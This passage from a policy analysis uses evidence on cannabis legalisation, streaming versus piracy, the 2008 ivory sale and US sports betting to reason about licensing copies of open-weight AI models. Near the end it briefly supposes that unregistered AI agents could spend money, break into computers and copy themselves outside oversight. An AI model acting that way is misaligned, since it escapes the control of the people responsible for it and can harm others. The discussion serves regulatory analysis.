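Use rose too, mostly in the first two years. In Health Canada's *Canadian Cannabis Survey 2024*, the share of people who had used cannabis for non-medical purposes in the past year rose from 22% in 2018 to 27% in 2020, and was 26% in 2024. Health Canada cautions that this survey may overstate cannabis use. Its *Canadian Substance Use Survey* (2026), which recruits respondents differently and includes medical use, found that overall use stayed at 32% between 2023 and 2025, while use among people aged 15 to 24 fell from 48% to 45%.

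The proportion of Canadians who considered regular cannabis smoking socially acceptable rose from 45% in 2018 to 53% in 2024, but the proportion who thought it carried a moderate or great risk also rose, from 72% to 77%. Legal sale seems to have made cannabis more accepted without leading people to think it is safe.

These surveys allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate. Of every 100 Canadians, 22 used cannabis in 2018, nearly all of them illegally. In 2024, 26 did, and if 72% of them bought legally, about 19 were legal buyers and 7 were not. Legalisation therefore added 19 legal users and removed 15 illegal ones, a displacement rate of about 79%. By this estimate, it reduced harm as long as a legal user's cannabis does less than 79% of the harm of an illegal user's. The true rate would be higher if use would have grown anyway, or if some people hid their use in the 2018 survey. It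 would be lower if heavy users were the ones who kept buying illegally, because the estimate counts people rather than the amount they use.

### California's two markets

Californians voted to legalise recreational cannabis in 2016, and licensed shops opened in 2018. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market 2024 Report* (2025), prepared by the consultancy ERA Economics, estimates that people in the state consumed 3.8 million pounds of cannabis in 2024, about 1.4 million from the licensed market and 2.4 million from the unlicensed one. It puts the licensed share at about 40%, up from 33% in 2019 but flat since 2021. Such estimates are uncertain. For 2019, Auriol and colleagues cite a press report that put the illegal share at about 80%, whereas the state's figure implies 67%.

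California's illegal cannabis market apparently grew even though its share of consumption stayed flat. Licensed production increased by 45% between 2021 and 2024. If licensed consumption grew at the same rate and remained 40% of the total, unlicensed consumption also grew by about 45%.

Licensing appears to have displaced even less of California's illegal production. Unlicensed growers produce an estimated 11.4 million pounds a year, 89% of the state's output. Most of it leaves California, according to MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says*. Licensed growers can't sell across state lines, so they can't compete for those customers. Records of the plants that police destroy suggest that unlicensed production is about as large as it was before legalisation.

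Licensed businesses in California also pay taxes that unlicensed ones avoid. The state suspended its cultivation tax in 2022, saving growers $161 per pound of flower, but many counties still charge their own taxes. Some take up to 10% of revenue, while Imperial County charges up to $25 per square foot of growing space. The regulator funds its enforcement from licence fees. Its report calls this a paradox because action against unlicensed growers helps licensed ones but also raises their costs.

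Local governments can ban cannabis shops. The California Department of Cannabis Control's *2024 Market Report Summary* (2025) lists local, state and federal prohibitions among the things that sustain demand for illicit cannabis. In 2020 California had 901 recreational retailers for 39.5 million people, or about two per 100,000, according to figures that Auriol and colleagues collected. Colorado had ten per 100,000 and Oregon had sixteen.

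The share of Californians who use cannabis rose from 12% in 2011 to 21% in 2021, according to federal surveys. Licensed shops can't explain the whole increase, because most of that decade had passed before the first recreational shops opened. Medical cannabis, however, had been legal since 1996.

### Uruguay's register

Uruguay offers the closest precedent for a licence with a register and limits on quantity. Under Law 19.172 of 2013, adult citizens and permanent residents who want legal cannabis register with a state institute and choose one source:

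- a pharmacy, which may sell them up to 40 grams a month;
- up to six plants at home, for a harvest of up to 480 grams a year;
- a club of 15 to 45 members, which may give each member up to 480 grams a year.

Each route provides at most 480 grams a year. Without the rule that each person may use only one route, someone could register for all three and collect 1,440 grams, enough to supply other people. But the rule also leaves home growers whose plants die with no legal source until they change their registration.

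The personal allowance was generous, at about 1.3 grams a day, but legal supply was small. Auriol and colleagues report that by the end of 2017 the government had approved only two producers, each for one tonne a year, in a market of 35 to 40 tonnes. Two tonnes would fill the full yearly allowance of about 4,200 people. Many pharmacists were also hostile to selling cannabis. Home growers and clubs had tight limits too, and did not make up the shortfall. Most users were still buying illegally several years after legalisation.

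Auriol and colleagues attribute this mainly to shortages and poor quality. Some users probably also stayed away because registering meant telling the state that they used cannabis. It would be hard to measure how many, because people also had little reason to register when the pharmacies had nothing to sell.

A copying licence could fail in the same way. A company's mandate might allow it forty copies, but that would be little use if the register had already reached its overall limit.

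### Germany's growing associations

Germany has allowed adults to possess and grow limited amounts of cannabis since April 2024, but it has no recreational shops. Adults can grow up to three plants at home or join a non-profit association of up to 500 members, which may give each member up to 50 grams a month. Associations need official approval and have to keep records, while home growers do not have to register.

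The government-commissioned EKOCAN evaluation found that the associations' output covered less than 0.1% of demand by April 2025, according to Sanity Group (2025), a cannabis company that has an interest in the result because it wants Germany to license shops. The second EKOCAN report found some growth, according to Sanity Group (2026). At most 3.5% of users could get cannabis from an association in 2025, and the authorities had approved only 366 associations nationwide. At full capacity, these would have had 183,000 members.

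Home growing, which requires no register or committee, attracted far more people than the legal route that requires both. The proportion of users who mainly grew their own cannabis rose from 5.4% in 2024 to 21.4% in 2025, though some may have been growing it before and only now felt safe to say so. The most common source, at 35.2%, was illegal supply through friends and acquaintances.

*Cannabis Use Largely Stable Following Partial Legalization* (Bindler and Stoica, 2026) found no systematic short-term change in use, based on surveys and traces of the drug in wastewater. A scheme that supplies so few new people would probably have little effect on total use. DocCheck's *Ergebnisse der ersten Evaluierung der Cannabislegalisierung* reports that the first evaluation indicated the existing legal supply could not displace the illegal market. The final evaluation is due in April 2028.

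### The price that drives out dealers

Auriol and colleagues model when illegal sellers leave the market. Under prohibition, the danger keeps competitors out, so dealers can charge well above their costs. If legal shops open at the dealers' old price, dealers can cut theirs and still make a profit. Quebec's government shops first charged 8 to 10 Canadian dollars a gram, close to the illegal price. By March 2019 the average illegal price in the province had fallen below $6, according to a website where buyers report what they paid.

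To drive dealers out, the legal price has to be low enough that they would lose their customers even if they sold at cost. Auriol and colleagues call this the eviction price. It can be written as

eviction price = b × (c + r)

where c is what it costs a dealer to supply an ounce, r is how much the risk of punishment puts buyers off, in dollars, and b is the quality of legal cannabis relative to illegal cannabis. For the United States, Auriol and colleagues set c at $50. They assume that an illegal buyer has a 0.1% chance of a $1,000 fine. On average that costs only about $1, but people tend to give small risks too much weight, which raises r to about $12. They put b at 1.58, because legal cannabis in Colorado was that much more potent than cannabis the police had seized. The eviction price is then 1.58 × $62, or about $98 an ounce.

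In the model, total use would rise by 53% to 92% at that price, depending on how strongly people respond to prices. Enforcement and better quality both raise the eviction price, so the government can charge more, which limits the increase in use.

| Policy | Eviction price per ounce | Predicted rise in use |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $98 | 53–92% |
| No enforcement against dealers, whose costs fall to $15 | $42 | 64–111% |
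| A $5,000 fine for buyers | $169 | 40–68% |
| Legal quality at 3 times illegal quality | $186 | 37–63% |
| A 1% chance of arrest for buyers | $197 | 35–60% |
| A 0.5% chance of arrest, a $4,000 fine and double quality | $422 | About zero |

A government that wants tax revenue has a reason to charge more than the eviction price, the highest legal price that would still drive dealers out of the market. In the main estimate, revenue is highest at about $297 an ounce. Across the scenarios, prices set to maximise revenue can leave dealers with up to 44% of the market.

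The model differs from Becker and colleagues' argument for a taxed legal market mostly in its assumptions about enforcement. Auriol and colleagues show that legalisation raises use if enforcement stays the same, while Becker and colleagues assume enough enforcement to sustain a very high tax. The last row of the table is close to the case Becker and colleagues assume.

### Does the model fit?

At first sight, California fits the model well. In 2018 an ounce cost $344 in its legal shops and $257 from illegal sellers. Both prices were far above the eviction price, so dealers could easily compete. Legal prices were much lower in Colorado ($143) and Oregon ($127), and by 2020 legal sellers had about 87% of the market in Colorado and 86% in Oregon. Use rose by almost 60% in each state within about three years, which Auriol and colleagues treat as evidence for the model.

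Evidence from California weakens that last match. Use there rose by 75% over ten years even though legal cannabis was expensive, so part of the increase in Colorado and Oregon might have happened without cheap legal supply.

Later events in California are also hard to explain by price alone. Inflation-adjusted wholesale prices for legal flower fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, yet the licensed share stayed at about 40%. Shoppers did not get the full benefit, because the retail markup rose from 3.1 in early 2020 to 3.9 in mid-2024. Illegal sellers may also have cut their prices. Lower prices also do little for people whose towns have no licensed shop. The model can treat convenience as part of quality, but it has no separate term for distance.

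Canada's market has changed in the direction the model predicts. The legal share rose as the price gap narrowed and the shops improved, and many people now pay $1.49 a gram extra to buy legally, as they would if they thought legal cannabis was better. But the proportion of people using cannabis rose by only about 18%, far less than the 53% to 92% predicted for the United States. This is partly because Canada has not reached an eviction price, since illegal sellers still have around a fifth of the market. Nobody has a good measure of b, and almost any result would fit the model with a suitable value. The model is therefore more reliable for predicting the direction of a policy's effect than its size.

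Quebec has the lowest legal sales per person in Canada, partly because it has stricter rules on which products shops may sell, according to Statistics Canada's *Control and sale of alcoholic beverages and cannabis* (2026). The Institut de la statistique du Québec's *After increasing between 2018 and 2021, cannabis use now on downward trend* reports that use in the province rose between those years but has since been falling. A regulator would welcome low legal sales if they mean that Quebecers use less cannabis, but not if they mean that Quebecers buy more from dealers.

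### A strict copy limit or a small illegal share

The eviction price works by making an illegal business unprofitable. But users can copy an open-weight model themselves, so there may be no business to close. This is closer to Germans getting cannabis from friends, where nobody needs to make a profit. An unregistered copy also costs no more to run than a registered one, whereas illegal cannabis is expensive to supply.

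A licence for AI copies therefore has to attract people by reducing their risk and making the copies more useful. If avoiding the risk of a penalty is worth $1 an hour, as before, and a registered copy earns $3 an hour more because some customers insist on registration, a company will register at any cost below $4 an hour. A hobbyist with no customers wouldn't earn the extra $3, so he wouldn't register even at a cost of $2 an hour.

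Some hobbyists would refuse to register for privacy reasons, whatever the price. Germany's experience suggests letting them run a few copies at home without registering, much as it lets people grow three cannabis plants. This would reduce the number of people breaking the law, but partly by legalizing what some people already do. The limit would also be hard to enforce, because copies on a private computer are harder to count than plants in a greenhouse and can multiply much faster.

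A tight copy limit keeps out people willing to pay and register. In a hypothetical example, companies want 10,000 self-started copies. The regulator registers copies up to the limit, and some of the unmet demand turns into illegal copies.

| Copy limit | Illegal copies if 10% of refused copies go ahead | Illegal share | Illegal copies if 2% go ahead | Illegal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 800 | 29% | 160 | 7% |
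| 5,000 | 500 | 9% | 100 | 2% |
| 9,000 | 100 | 1% | 20 | 0.2% |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 9,000 cuts the illegal share from 29% to 1%, but it also raises the total number of copies from 2,800 to 9,100. A regulator who wants few copies overall would choose the lowest limit in the table, while one who wants few illegal copies would choose the highest. Stronger enforcement eases this conflict, as it does in the cannabis model. If only 2% of refused copies are made anyway, a limit of 2,000 leaves fewer illegal copies than a limit of 5,000 does when 10% are made anyway.

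In this example, the displacement rate from raising the limit equals the share of refused copies that people would make illegally anyway. Good enforcement lowers that share, which weakens the case for a generous limit. The same reasoning applies to personal limits, such as Estonia's plan for one agent each, if people who want a second agent would run it unregistered.

The cautious start that the Institute of Medicine's advice favours makes it harder to win customers from illegal dealers early. For that reason, Auriol and colleagues would have preferred California to start with low taxes, better legal products and tougher enforcement. Canada recovered from its early shortages within about four years, so the harm from a restrictive start need not be permanent. But a cannabis user has to buy again every few weeks and can try a legal shop each time, while somebody with a working unregistered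 AI copy never has to go back to a seller. If fear of a rare disaster justifies a low limit anyway, the regulator should pay for strong enforcement from the first day, preferably out of general taxes so that registered companies don't bear the cost.

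## Did legal streaming reduce piracy?

Legal streaming has probably reduced piracy, most clearly in music. But piracy rose again for a few years after 2020, and people still visit pirate websites well over a hundred billion times a year. Streaming is a closer comparison to AI copying than methadone or cannabis, because the illegal good in both cases is a file. Streaming companies competed with free files by selling access rather than copies.

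### From buying files to renting access

Customers of online shops such as Apple's iTunes bought tracks and kept the files, whereas Spotify subscribers can play anything in the catalogue but lose access when they stop paying. In *Streaming Reaches Flood Stage*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2015) describe streaming as renting music instead of selling it, and use a simple model to explain how it could win over pirates.

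In the model, a listener pirates a song if she minds the trouble less than paying the price. Suppose, with invented figures, that a track costs $1 and that finding a pirated copy is as unpleasant for her as losing 40 cents. She will pirate any song worth more than 40 cents to her, and a shop could win her back only by charging less than that. A streaming service can charge $10 a month for everything. If she wants 50 songs a month, pirating them would be as unpleasant as losing $20, so she is better off subscribing. Someone who wants only ten songs would keep pirating unless the service had a free version. In 2015 about three-quarters of Spotify's 60 million users were on its free version, which played advertisements.

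### NBC's withdrawal from iTunes

The clearest test of whether legal supply reduces piracy came from a pricing dispute between Apple and the American television network NBC. NBC wanted to vary the prices of its shows on iTunes, while Apple insisted on one price for nearly every episode. On 1 December 2007, Apple removed NBC's older episodes from the shop. Danaher, Dhanasobhon and colleagues (2010), in *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers*, tracked daily downloads through Mininova, a popular site for finding pirated files on the BitTorrent file-sharing system, and compared the two weeks before the removal with the two weeks after it. ABC, CBS and Fox had kept their shows on iTunes, so changes in the piracy of those shows indicated how piracy of NBC's shows would have changed without the removal.

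Piracy of NBC's shows rose by 11.4% relative to the other networks', or about 48,000 downloads a day. That was roughly twice the number of NBC episodes that iTunes had been selling, so each lost sale led to about two illegal downloads.

Danaher and colleagues attribute this to piracy being hard only at first. Viewers had to learn to use BitTorrent, and some had to overcome their scruples, but after that every episode was free, so they downloaded more than they used to buy. Piracy of the other networks' shows also rose, by 5.8%. The new pirates may have started downloading those shows too, but the researchers had no comparison group with which to check this.

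When NBC returned to iTunes in September 2008, piracy of its shows fell by a smaller amount that was not statistically significant. A new television season was starting at the same time, which made the comparison less reliable. But the weak response is consistent with people who had already learned to pirate seeing little reason to stop. A government that banned self-started AI copying and introduced a licence some years later could face the same problem. By then, people with unregistered copies would own the hardware and know how to use it, so the licence would probably displace fewer illegal copies than one introduced at the outset.

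The NBC figures also imply that before the removal, people were pirating about 420,000 of the network's episodes a day and buying about 24,000. iTunes kept some viewers from pirating but did not come close to replacing piracy. It sold downloads, so the experiment did not test streaming. According to slides from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, piracy of ABC's shows fell after the network added them to Hulu, a streaming service.

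### Spotify and unpaid downloads

Aguiar and Waldfogel studied music streaming by comparing countries where Spotify grew at different speeds. They combined weekly streams of each country's 50 most popular songs, from April 2013 to March 2015, with song sales in 21 countries and BitTorrent downloads of music by 8,000 artists. In their preferred estimate, 47 extra streams displaced one unpaid download and 137 displaced one sale, or about 21 unpaid downloads and 7 sales per thousand streams.

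Streaming displaced only about one pirated download for every 47 streams, a rate of about 2%. But a stream is a single play, while someone who downloads a song may play it dozens of times. If the average pirated track got 47 plays, streaming would have replaced pirated listening one for one. A regulator of AI copying would have the same reason to compare hours of use instead of numbers of copies.

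The estimate depends on comparing whole countries. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared individual artists, they found the opposite: artists with more streaming also had more unpaid downloading, probably because popular artists get more of both. National totals avoid that problem, but only if Spotify's growth was unrelated to changes in demand for music. The piracy data stop at the end of 2013, nine months after the streaming data begin. The journal version, *As streaming reaches flood stage, does it stimulate or depress music sales?* (2018), still concludes that streaming displaces piracy, although it could not separate the effects of different streaming services.

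Rights holders gained little money from the shift to streaming. At the payment rates in the 2015 paper, 137 streams earned them about 96 cents and displaced a sale worth 82 cents, which Aguiar and Waldfogel call roughly revenue-neutral. (Waldfogel had been a consultant to Pandora, another streaming service.) A legal channel can reduce illegal copying without making its suppliers much richer, so AI companies might need a reason other than higher revenue to keep a licensed service cheap.

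### What blocking pirate sites added

Courts and governments were making piracy harder while legal services grew, so the fall in piracy cannot all be credited to streaming. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) studied three rounds of British court orders that required internet providers to block pirate sites. It followed a large panel of internet users and tested whether those who had relied most on the blocked sites changed their behaviour most.

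In 2012 the providers blocked only The Pirate Bay, the most popular pirate site in the country. Its users then visited other pirate sites more often, along with sites offering VPNs, which let people get round a block by appearing to be in another country. They did not turn to legal services. The providers blocked 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. After each of these later rounds, affected users pirated less and used legal subscription services 7% to 12% more.

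Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of finding a replacement. Most users of The Pirate Bay probably knew another site, but someone who lost several at once had to find an unfamiliar one, learn how it worked and risk malware, which made legal services more attractive. This explanation fits the evidence, though film studios have an interest in it. In an earlier version of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang (2018) disclose that their research programme received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which had no control over the work.

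The researchers also contrast two shutdowns. Megaupload stored more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated files, and sales of blockbuster films rose after the authorities closed it. Kino.to, a German site, only linked to files stored elsewhere, and new link sites soon replaced it. Taking down a website that hosts an open-weight model would remove the files, as with Megaupload, but the result might be closer to Kino.to. Anyone who has downloaded the model's weights can post the whole model again, which is much easier than rebuilding a 25-petabyte library.

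### The fall, the rebound and the latest figures

The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) measures piracy as visits to pirate websites per internet user per month. Wolters Kluwer's *EUIPO publishes report on Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* describes a decline in television, music and film piracy between 2017 and 2020. Digital TV News' *EU digital piracy up 3.3% in 2022* reported a subsequent rebound, and EUIPO's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2024) found that piracy had grown until the end of 2021 and then levelled off, at 10.2 visits a month in 2023. Half of those visits were for television and only 0.6 a month were for music. Bornas Cayuela's *Online Copyright Infringement in the European Union* (2026), a presentation of data up to 2024, gives a lower figure of 9.2 visits a month.

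Worldwide figures come from MUSO, a company that sells anti-piracy services and so gains when rights holders worry about piracy. MUSO's *Unlicensed Demand Report* (2023) counted over 219 billion visits to pirate sites in 2022. The total was 216.3 billion in 2024 and fell 14.2% to 185.6 billion in 2025, according to MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026). The fall is somewhat easier to believe because MUSO has no obvious commercial reason to report one. EUIPO's website data also come from MUSO, so neither series independently confirms the other.

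| Content | Visits in 2024 (billions) | Visits in 2025 (billions) | Change | MUSO's main explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 96.8 | 83.4 | −13.8% | Still high because competing services split the catalogue |
| Publishing | 66.4 | 65.8 | −0.9% | Fan translations of manga (Japanese comics) appear before licensed ones |
| Film | 24.3 | 16.8 | −30.9% | Faster legal release online, and fewer big films after the 2023 Hollywood strikes |
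| Software | 14.9 | 11.2 | −24.5% | Software makers moved to cloud subscriptions |
| Music | 14.0 | 8.4 | −40.3% | Cheap, convenient licensed streaming |

Visits to pirate websites are an imperfect measure of piracy. MUSO points out that one visit can mean watching an episode or downloading thousands of songs. Some viewers have also moved to illegal IPTV services, which deliver television over the internet through an app or a box. A subscriber may watch for months without visiting a pirate website. Visits to the sites that sell these services rose by 10% in the EU in 2023, according to EUIPO's *Europeans access illegal content online 10 times each month* (2024).

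Legal streaming has become a source of pirated music. Stream-ripping tools save audio from licensed services as files, and stream-ripping accounted for nearly half of visits for pirated music in the EU in 2023. The AI equivalent of this diversion would be a customer using a licensed model's answers to train an unregistered model, which would be inferior to the original.

### Why did piracy come back?

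Music piracy lost popularity and video piracy did not. A common explanation, given in Advanced Television's *Survey* (2026), is that films and series are now spread across too many services. A single subscription covers most of the music anyone wants, while a viewer may need several to follow a handful of series. Television attracts about ten times as many pirate visits as music. More people pay for video than for music, so a lack of subscribers doesn't explain the gap. In 2025, 32.7% of EU internet users had a paid video subscription and 23.0% had one for music, according to The Brussels Times' *Streaming surged to Europe's top pick as music and news lag*.

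Split catalogues explain why television piracy is high better than they explain why it rises and falls. Music piracy also partly recovered between 2021 and 2023, even though music services still had comprehensive catalogues. Television piracy fell in 2025, although MUSO still describes the television market as fractured.

Rising subscription prices could also have brought pirates back. The listener in the earlier example, for whom the trouble of pirating was equivalent to paying $20 a month, would return to piracy if her subscription rose to $25. But the available evidence mostly concerns whether people can afford to pay, not what happened when prices rose. OBI's *New EUIPO Study* says that income inequality and youth unemployment contribute to demand for piracy, and MUSO blames unaffordable prices for some of the piracy in Southeast Asia. Neither finding separates the effect of price rises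 from that of other changes after 2020.

Enforcement may account for part of the recent fall in piracy. In France, the audience for illegal streams and downloads shrank by 34% between 2021 and 2025, while piracy across the EU was flat for at least two years (Paoli-Lebailly, 2026, *France*). In Singapore, the share of consumers using pirated content dropped from 38% to 25% in one year, while the average for eight Asia-Pacific markets fell only from 46% to 44% (Mann, 2026, *Survey*). Italy blocked over 100,000 sites in a year, and a survey cited by Pekic (2026, *Italy*) found that 37% of Italians pirated content in 2025, fewer than in either of the two previous years. The French regulator and the Asian industry group credit their own campaigns, so their explanations should be treated with some caution, but large falls under heavy blocking are consistent with the British research.

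Piracy is still common. In the US survey that Advanced Television reported, 37% of people who used streaming services had recently watched or listened to paid content without paying. Mann reports that 73% of pirates in the Asia-Pacific survey said they would pay for legal content in some form if pirate services disappeared, but only 42% said they would consider a streaming subscription. These answers may not match what people would actually do.

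### Renting access to an AI model

Hosted access to an AI model works much like Spotify, because the customer never receives the weights. Software companies likewise gave pirates fewer files to copy when they moved their programs to the cloud. A licensed channel could make audited hosts (the supervised cloud providers proposed in the discussion of methadone) the easiest place to run a copy. Most users wouldn't need to buy hardware or install updates, and they could use models too large for a home computer.

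Some evidence suggests that people who like open-weight models are happy to let someone else run them. Open-weight models handled a third of OpenRouter's text in late 2025, all of it for people sending requests to a model on another machine. These users wanted an open-weight model, perhaps for its price, but not necessarily their own copy. OpenRouter's figures don't count people who run models at home, and hosting may not satisfy their reasons for doing so.

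Price is the easiest of these to deal with, at least for light users. Suppose a suitable computer costs $3,000 and lasts three years, and a hosted copy costs $1 an hour. Ignoring electricity, the computer pays for itself after 3,000 hours of use, or nearly three hours a day for three years. A hobbyist who uses AI for an hour each evening would save money by renting. Someone who keeps an agent running day and night would pay about $26,000 for hosting over that time, almost nine times the price of the computer. Hosting is least attractive to the heaviest users, who may also be the most likely to want more copies. Once they own the computer, they can keep using it at little further expense, like the NBC viewers who had already learned to use BitTorrent.

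Privacy is a harder problem. Spotify knows what its customers play, and most of them seem to accept that. An AI user may be sending medical records or company secrets, and an audited host adds another party who might see them. A hospital could negotiate a contract limiting what the host and the auditors may read, but a hobbyist could not, so a licence would need to set such limits for everyone. For example, it could let auditors inspect a copy's actions but not its private conversations.

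The third attraction of a private copy is freedom from restrictions. A hosted model may refuse requests, and the host might not let customers retrain it. Copy protection similarly restricted buyers of digital media by stopping them from moving files between devices. Danaher and colleagues' iTunes paper cites two studies arguing that copy protection may have increased piracy by making the legal product less useful. Music shops could drop copy protection and still sell music, but an AI host can't drop all its restrictions. It could stop refusing requests needlessly, and probably should, but giving up audits or the copy limit would defeat the purpose of the licence. It also has to turn away customers who plan to use the model for fraud, whereas streaming companies never had to reject customers over how they planned to use a song.

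An illegal copy of an AI agent could also do more harm than an illegal copy of a song. Pirated files can carry malware, but rights holders mainly lose revenue, and they lose at most one sale per copy. At 82 cents a track, a thousand pirated tracks cost them no more than $820. Unlike a song, a single unregistered agent can act while its owner is asleep. It can send messages, spend money and break into computers, and it may be able to start more copies of itself. Winning over 95% of illegal users would therefore satisfy a record company but might not be enough for an AI regulator.

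## When does a legal channel enlarge the total?

A legal channel enlarges the total whenever it adds more legal trade than it displaces illegal trade, which is probably the usual result. In worse cases, the illegal trade grows too. Elephant poaching appears to have jumped after a one-off legal sale of ivory in 2008, though the experts who advise on the monitoring data reject that finding. In the United States, legal sports betting has increased the total amount people bet, and illegal betting appears to have grown as well, according to the industry's own figures.

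Legal supply can enlarge a trade in three ways. It removes stigma and legal risk, which brings in people who had stayed away. It creates businesses that advertise and lobby for looser rules. It also makes illegal goods harder to identify, since an inspector can no longer assume that any goods they find are illegal.

### How displacement can fail

Hsiang and Sekar (2016), in *Does Legalization Reduce Black Market Activity?*, added the effects of stigma and cover to the standard economic argument for legalisation. Rearranged, their model gives the change in illegal sales for each unit sold legally as:

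(s × (n − 1) + d × m) / (s + d)

Here, s is how much more illegal sellers supply when the price rises by $1, and d is how much less their customers buy. At any given price, each legal unit raises the amount of illegal goods people want by n, and raises the amount sellers can supply by m because legal goods hide illegal ones.

If n and m are both zero and s equals d, each legal tonne removes only half a tonne from the illegal trade, because sellers who lose customers to the legal market cut their prices and attract other buyers. The displacement rate is then 50%, and the total grows by half a tonne. If n and m are each 0.5, the illegal trade stays the same size and the total grows by a full tonne. If they are any higher, the illegal trade grows.

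In this model, the amount of legal supply changes the size of the effect but not its direction. A low copy limit would therefore keep the damage from a bad licence small, but would not make the licence beneficial.

### The ivory sale of 2008

CITES, the treaty organisation that regulates trade in endangered species, banned the international ivory trade in 1989. It allowed one sale to Japan in 1999, but nobody was collecting the data needed to measure the effect on poaching. CITES then set up a monitoring programme at 79 sites in Africa and Asia. In July 2008 it approved China as a second buyer, and that autumn China bought 62 tons and Japan 45. The ivory came from southern African stockpiles of tusks from elephants that had died naturally or been killed in official control operations. Supporters of the sale expected the legal ivory to undercut the poachers.

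Field workers at the monitoring sites record how each elephant they find dead had died. Hsiang and Sekar studied the proportion of carcasses that were illegal kills, because a raw count also rises when there are more elephants or when field workers search harder. They compared each of 77 sites with its own average between 2003 and 2013, so that permanent differences between sites would not affect the result.

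The proportion averaged 0.34 before 2008 and 0.50 from 2008 on. Most of the rise, 0.13, came abruptly in 2008. For a site with about 13 legal or natural deaths a year, that jump means roughly 11.6 illegal kills instead of 7, an increase of 66%. Hsiang and Sekar also estimate that ivory smuggling out of Africa rose by 71%. They found no matching change in natural elephant deaths.

Reduced stigma and legal cover for smuggled ivory both seem to have played a part. According to Princeton University's *After legal-ivory experiment, black markets thrive from greater demand, less risk* (2016), observers reported a surge in demand once ivory was legally available and more visible. Chinese state television presented ivory as a legitimate investment. China required a photo ID card for any legal carving larger than a trinket, but carvings with similar motifs looked alike in the tiny photographs. Christy,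 whom Hsiang and Sekar quote, says dealers sold carvings without their cards and used the cards to pass off carvings made from smuggled ivory. The cards became valuable enough for people to trade them separately.

### The dispute over the carcasses

The experts who advise CITES on its monitoring data rejected the finding. *A Statement from the MIKE and ETIS Technical Advisory Group* (2016) argues that poaching rose steadily from 2006 to 2011, apart from a dip in 2009. It suggests other possible causes, including the financial crisis, cheaper shipping and a nine-year moratorium on further legal sales, and points out that rhino poaching increased rapidly without any legal sale of rhino horn.

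Their main statistical complaint is that Hsiang and Sekar gave every site equal weight. According to a post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog, this could matter because 24 of the 77 sites averaged fewer than three carcasses, while seven large sites accounted for 51.5% of all illegal kills. At a site with one natural death and one illegal kill, a second illegal kill raises the proportion of deaths that were illegal kills from 0.5 to 0.67. Fiona Underwood, a member of the advisory group, found that the result no longer held when she weighted the data by the number of carcasses.

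Hsiang and Sekar's *Evidence Should Be Used in Global Management of Endangered Species* (2016) replies that poaching itself adds carcasses, so weighting by each year's count gives the worst years too much influence. When they weighted each site by its average count over the whole period, the jump was 0.128, almost the same as the original 0.129. They also tested the rival causes. Shipping was expensive in 2008 and became cheap only in 2009, and CITES had agreed to the moratorium in 2007. Chinese sales of gold, jewellery and diamonds did not jump in 2008, and neither did poaching of rhinos, tigers or leopards in the more limited data available. Hsiang and Sekar add that they never claimed the sale was the only cause.

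The reply answers the weighting objection fairly well, but the jump is still hard to link to the sale. CITES published only annual figures, so the 2008 figure includes six months of poaching before the July announcement. When Hsiang and Sekar used only the two or three years on either side of the announcement, the estimated jump was about as large but no longer statistically significant. The new legal ivory also did not reach China until spring 2009, so it could not have hidden smuggled ivory there in 2008. For the sale to have caused the 2008 jump, poachers would have had to act in anticipation. That is plausible because ivory keeps well, but it is a different explanation from ID cards and changing tastes.

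The 66% figure is therefore uncertain, but the advisory group's version also does not show the lasting fall in poaching that supporters of the sale hoped for.

The ivory market weakened later, as the United States and China tightened their rules. By 2018 wholesale prices in the main buying countries were a third of their 2014 level, according to Daily Maverick (2024), and other signs also suggested that supply had outgrown demand. Lower prices alone are not conclusive, because in Hsiang and Sekar's model better cover for smugglers also lowers prices. CITES members have remained cautious about legal sales. On 29 November 2025 they voted overwhelmingly against letting Namibia sell its stockpile, according to White, Ikeazor and Scanlon, who welcomed the result in *Prohibition of ivory trade*.

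### Sports betting after 2018

In 2018 the US Supreme Court overturned a federal law that had kept sports betting illegal in most states. *Written Testimony of Bill Miller* (2026) reports that 39 states and Washington, D.C. had legal betting by May 2026. Miller runs the American Gaming Association (AGA), the casino industry's main trade body, which produces the best-known estimates of illegal betting. This table uses the AGA figures in Legal Sports Report's *Illegal Sports Betting Share Falling As Legal Market Grows* (2025). The 2022 amounts are calculated from the reported shares and changes.

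| | 2022 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal bets | About $96 billion | $172 billion |
| Illegal bets | About $64 billion | $84 billion |
| Illegal share of bets | 40% | 33% |
| Illegal share of revenue | 36% | 24% |
| Adults likely to bet illegally | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The illegal share of betting fell while the amount of illegal betting grew, as in the earlier example of a copying licence that lowered the illegal share but left more illegal copies. The share of bettors who use only illegal sites fell from 15% to 10%, which the American Gaming Association says proves that consumers are moving to the legal market. But another 36% of bettors use both legal and illegal sites, and the illegal-only share would also fall if someone downloaded a legal app and kept using his illegal bookmaker.

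These figures don't show that legalisation caused the growth in illegal betting. The AGA estimates that illegal online casinos' revenue has risen by nearly 38% since 2022, although only eight states allow legal ones, and that illegal sports betting revenue grew by about 30%. Illegal gambling may have grown at much the same rate with or without a legal competitor.

The estimates are also doubtful. They rely on a survey of about 2,400 adults, which the researchers adjusted for misreporting using data from legal markets. In *‘Completely Made Up Numbers’*, published on a website critical of the industry, Pempus (2025) points out that two AGA members gave figures very different from these estimates. The owner of the Circa sportsbook put the illegal share at 75% of bets, and an official at Churchill Downs put it at 74% of revenue. The industry can use both kinds of figure, since a large illegal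 market is an argument for legalising betting in more states, and a shrinking share suggests that legalisation works.

There is better evidence that legal betting drew in new money. *Gambling Away Stability* (Baker, Balthrop and colleagues, 2025) used bank and credit card records from 230,000 households and relied on states legalising betting at different times. It found that each $1 of betting reduced households' net investments by about $1, and that sports betting did not displace other gambling or spending. Fortune's *Americans are draining stock portfolios to shovel more money into sports betting* reports that households' bets increased by $1,100 a year in states that legalised online betting, and that net investments fell by nearly 14%.

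The fall in investment suggests that most of the money was new to gambling, because a bettor who only switched from an illegal bookmaker to an app would have as much left to invest as before. Some of the apparent growth could still come from switching, since bank records would miss cash paid to an illegal bookmaker.

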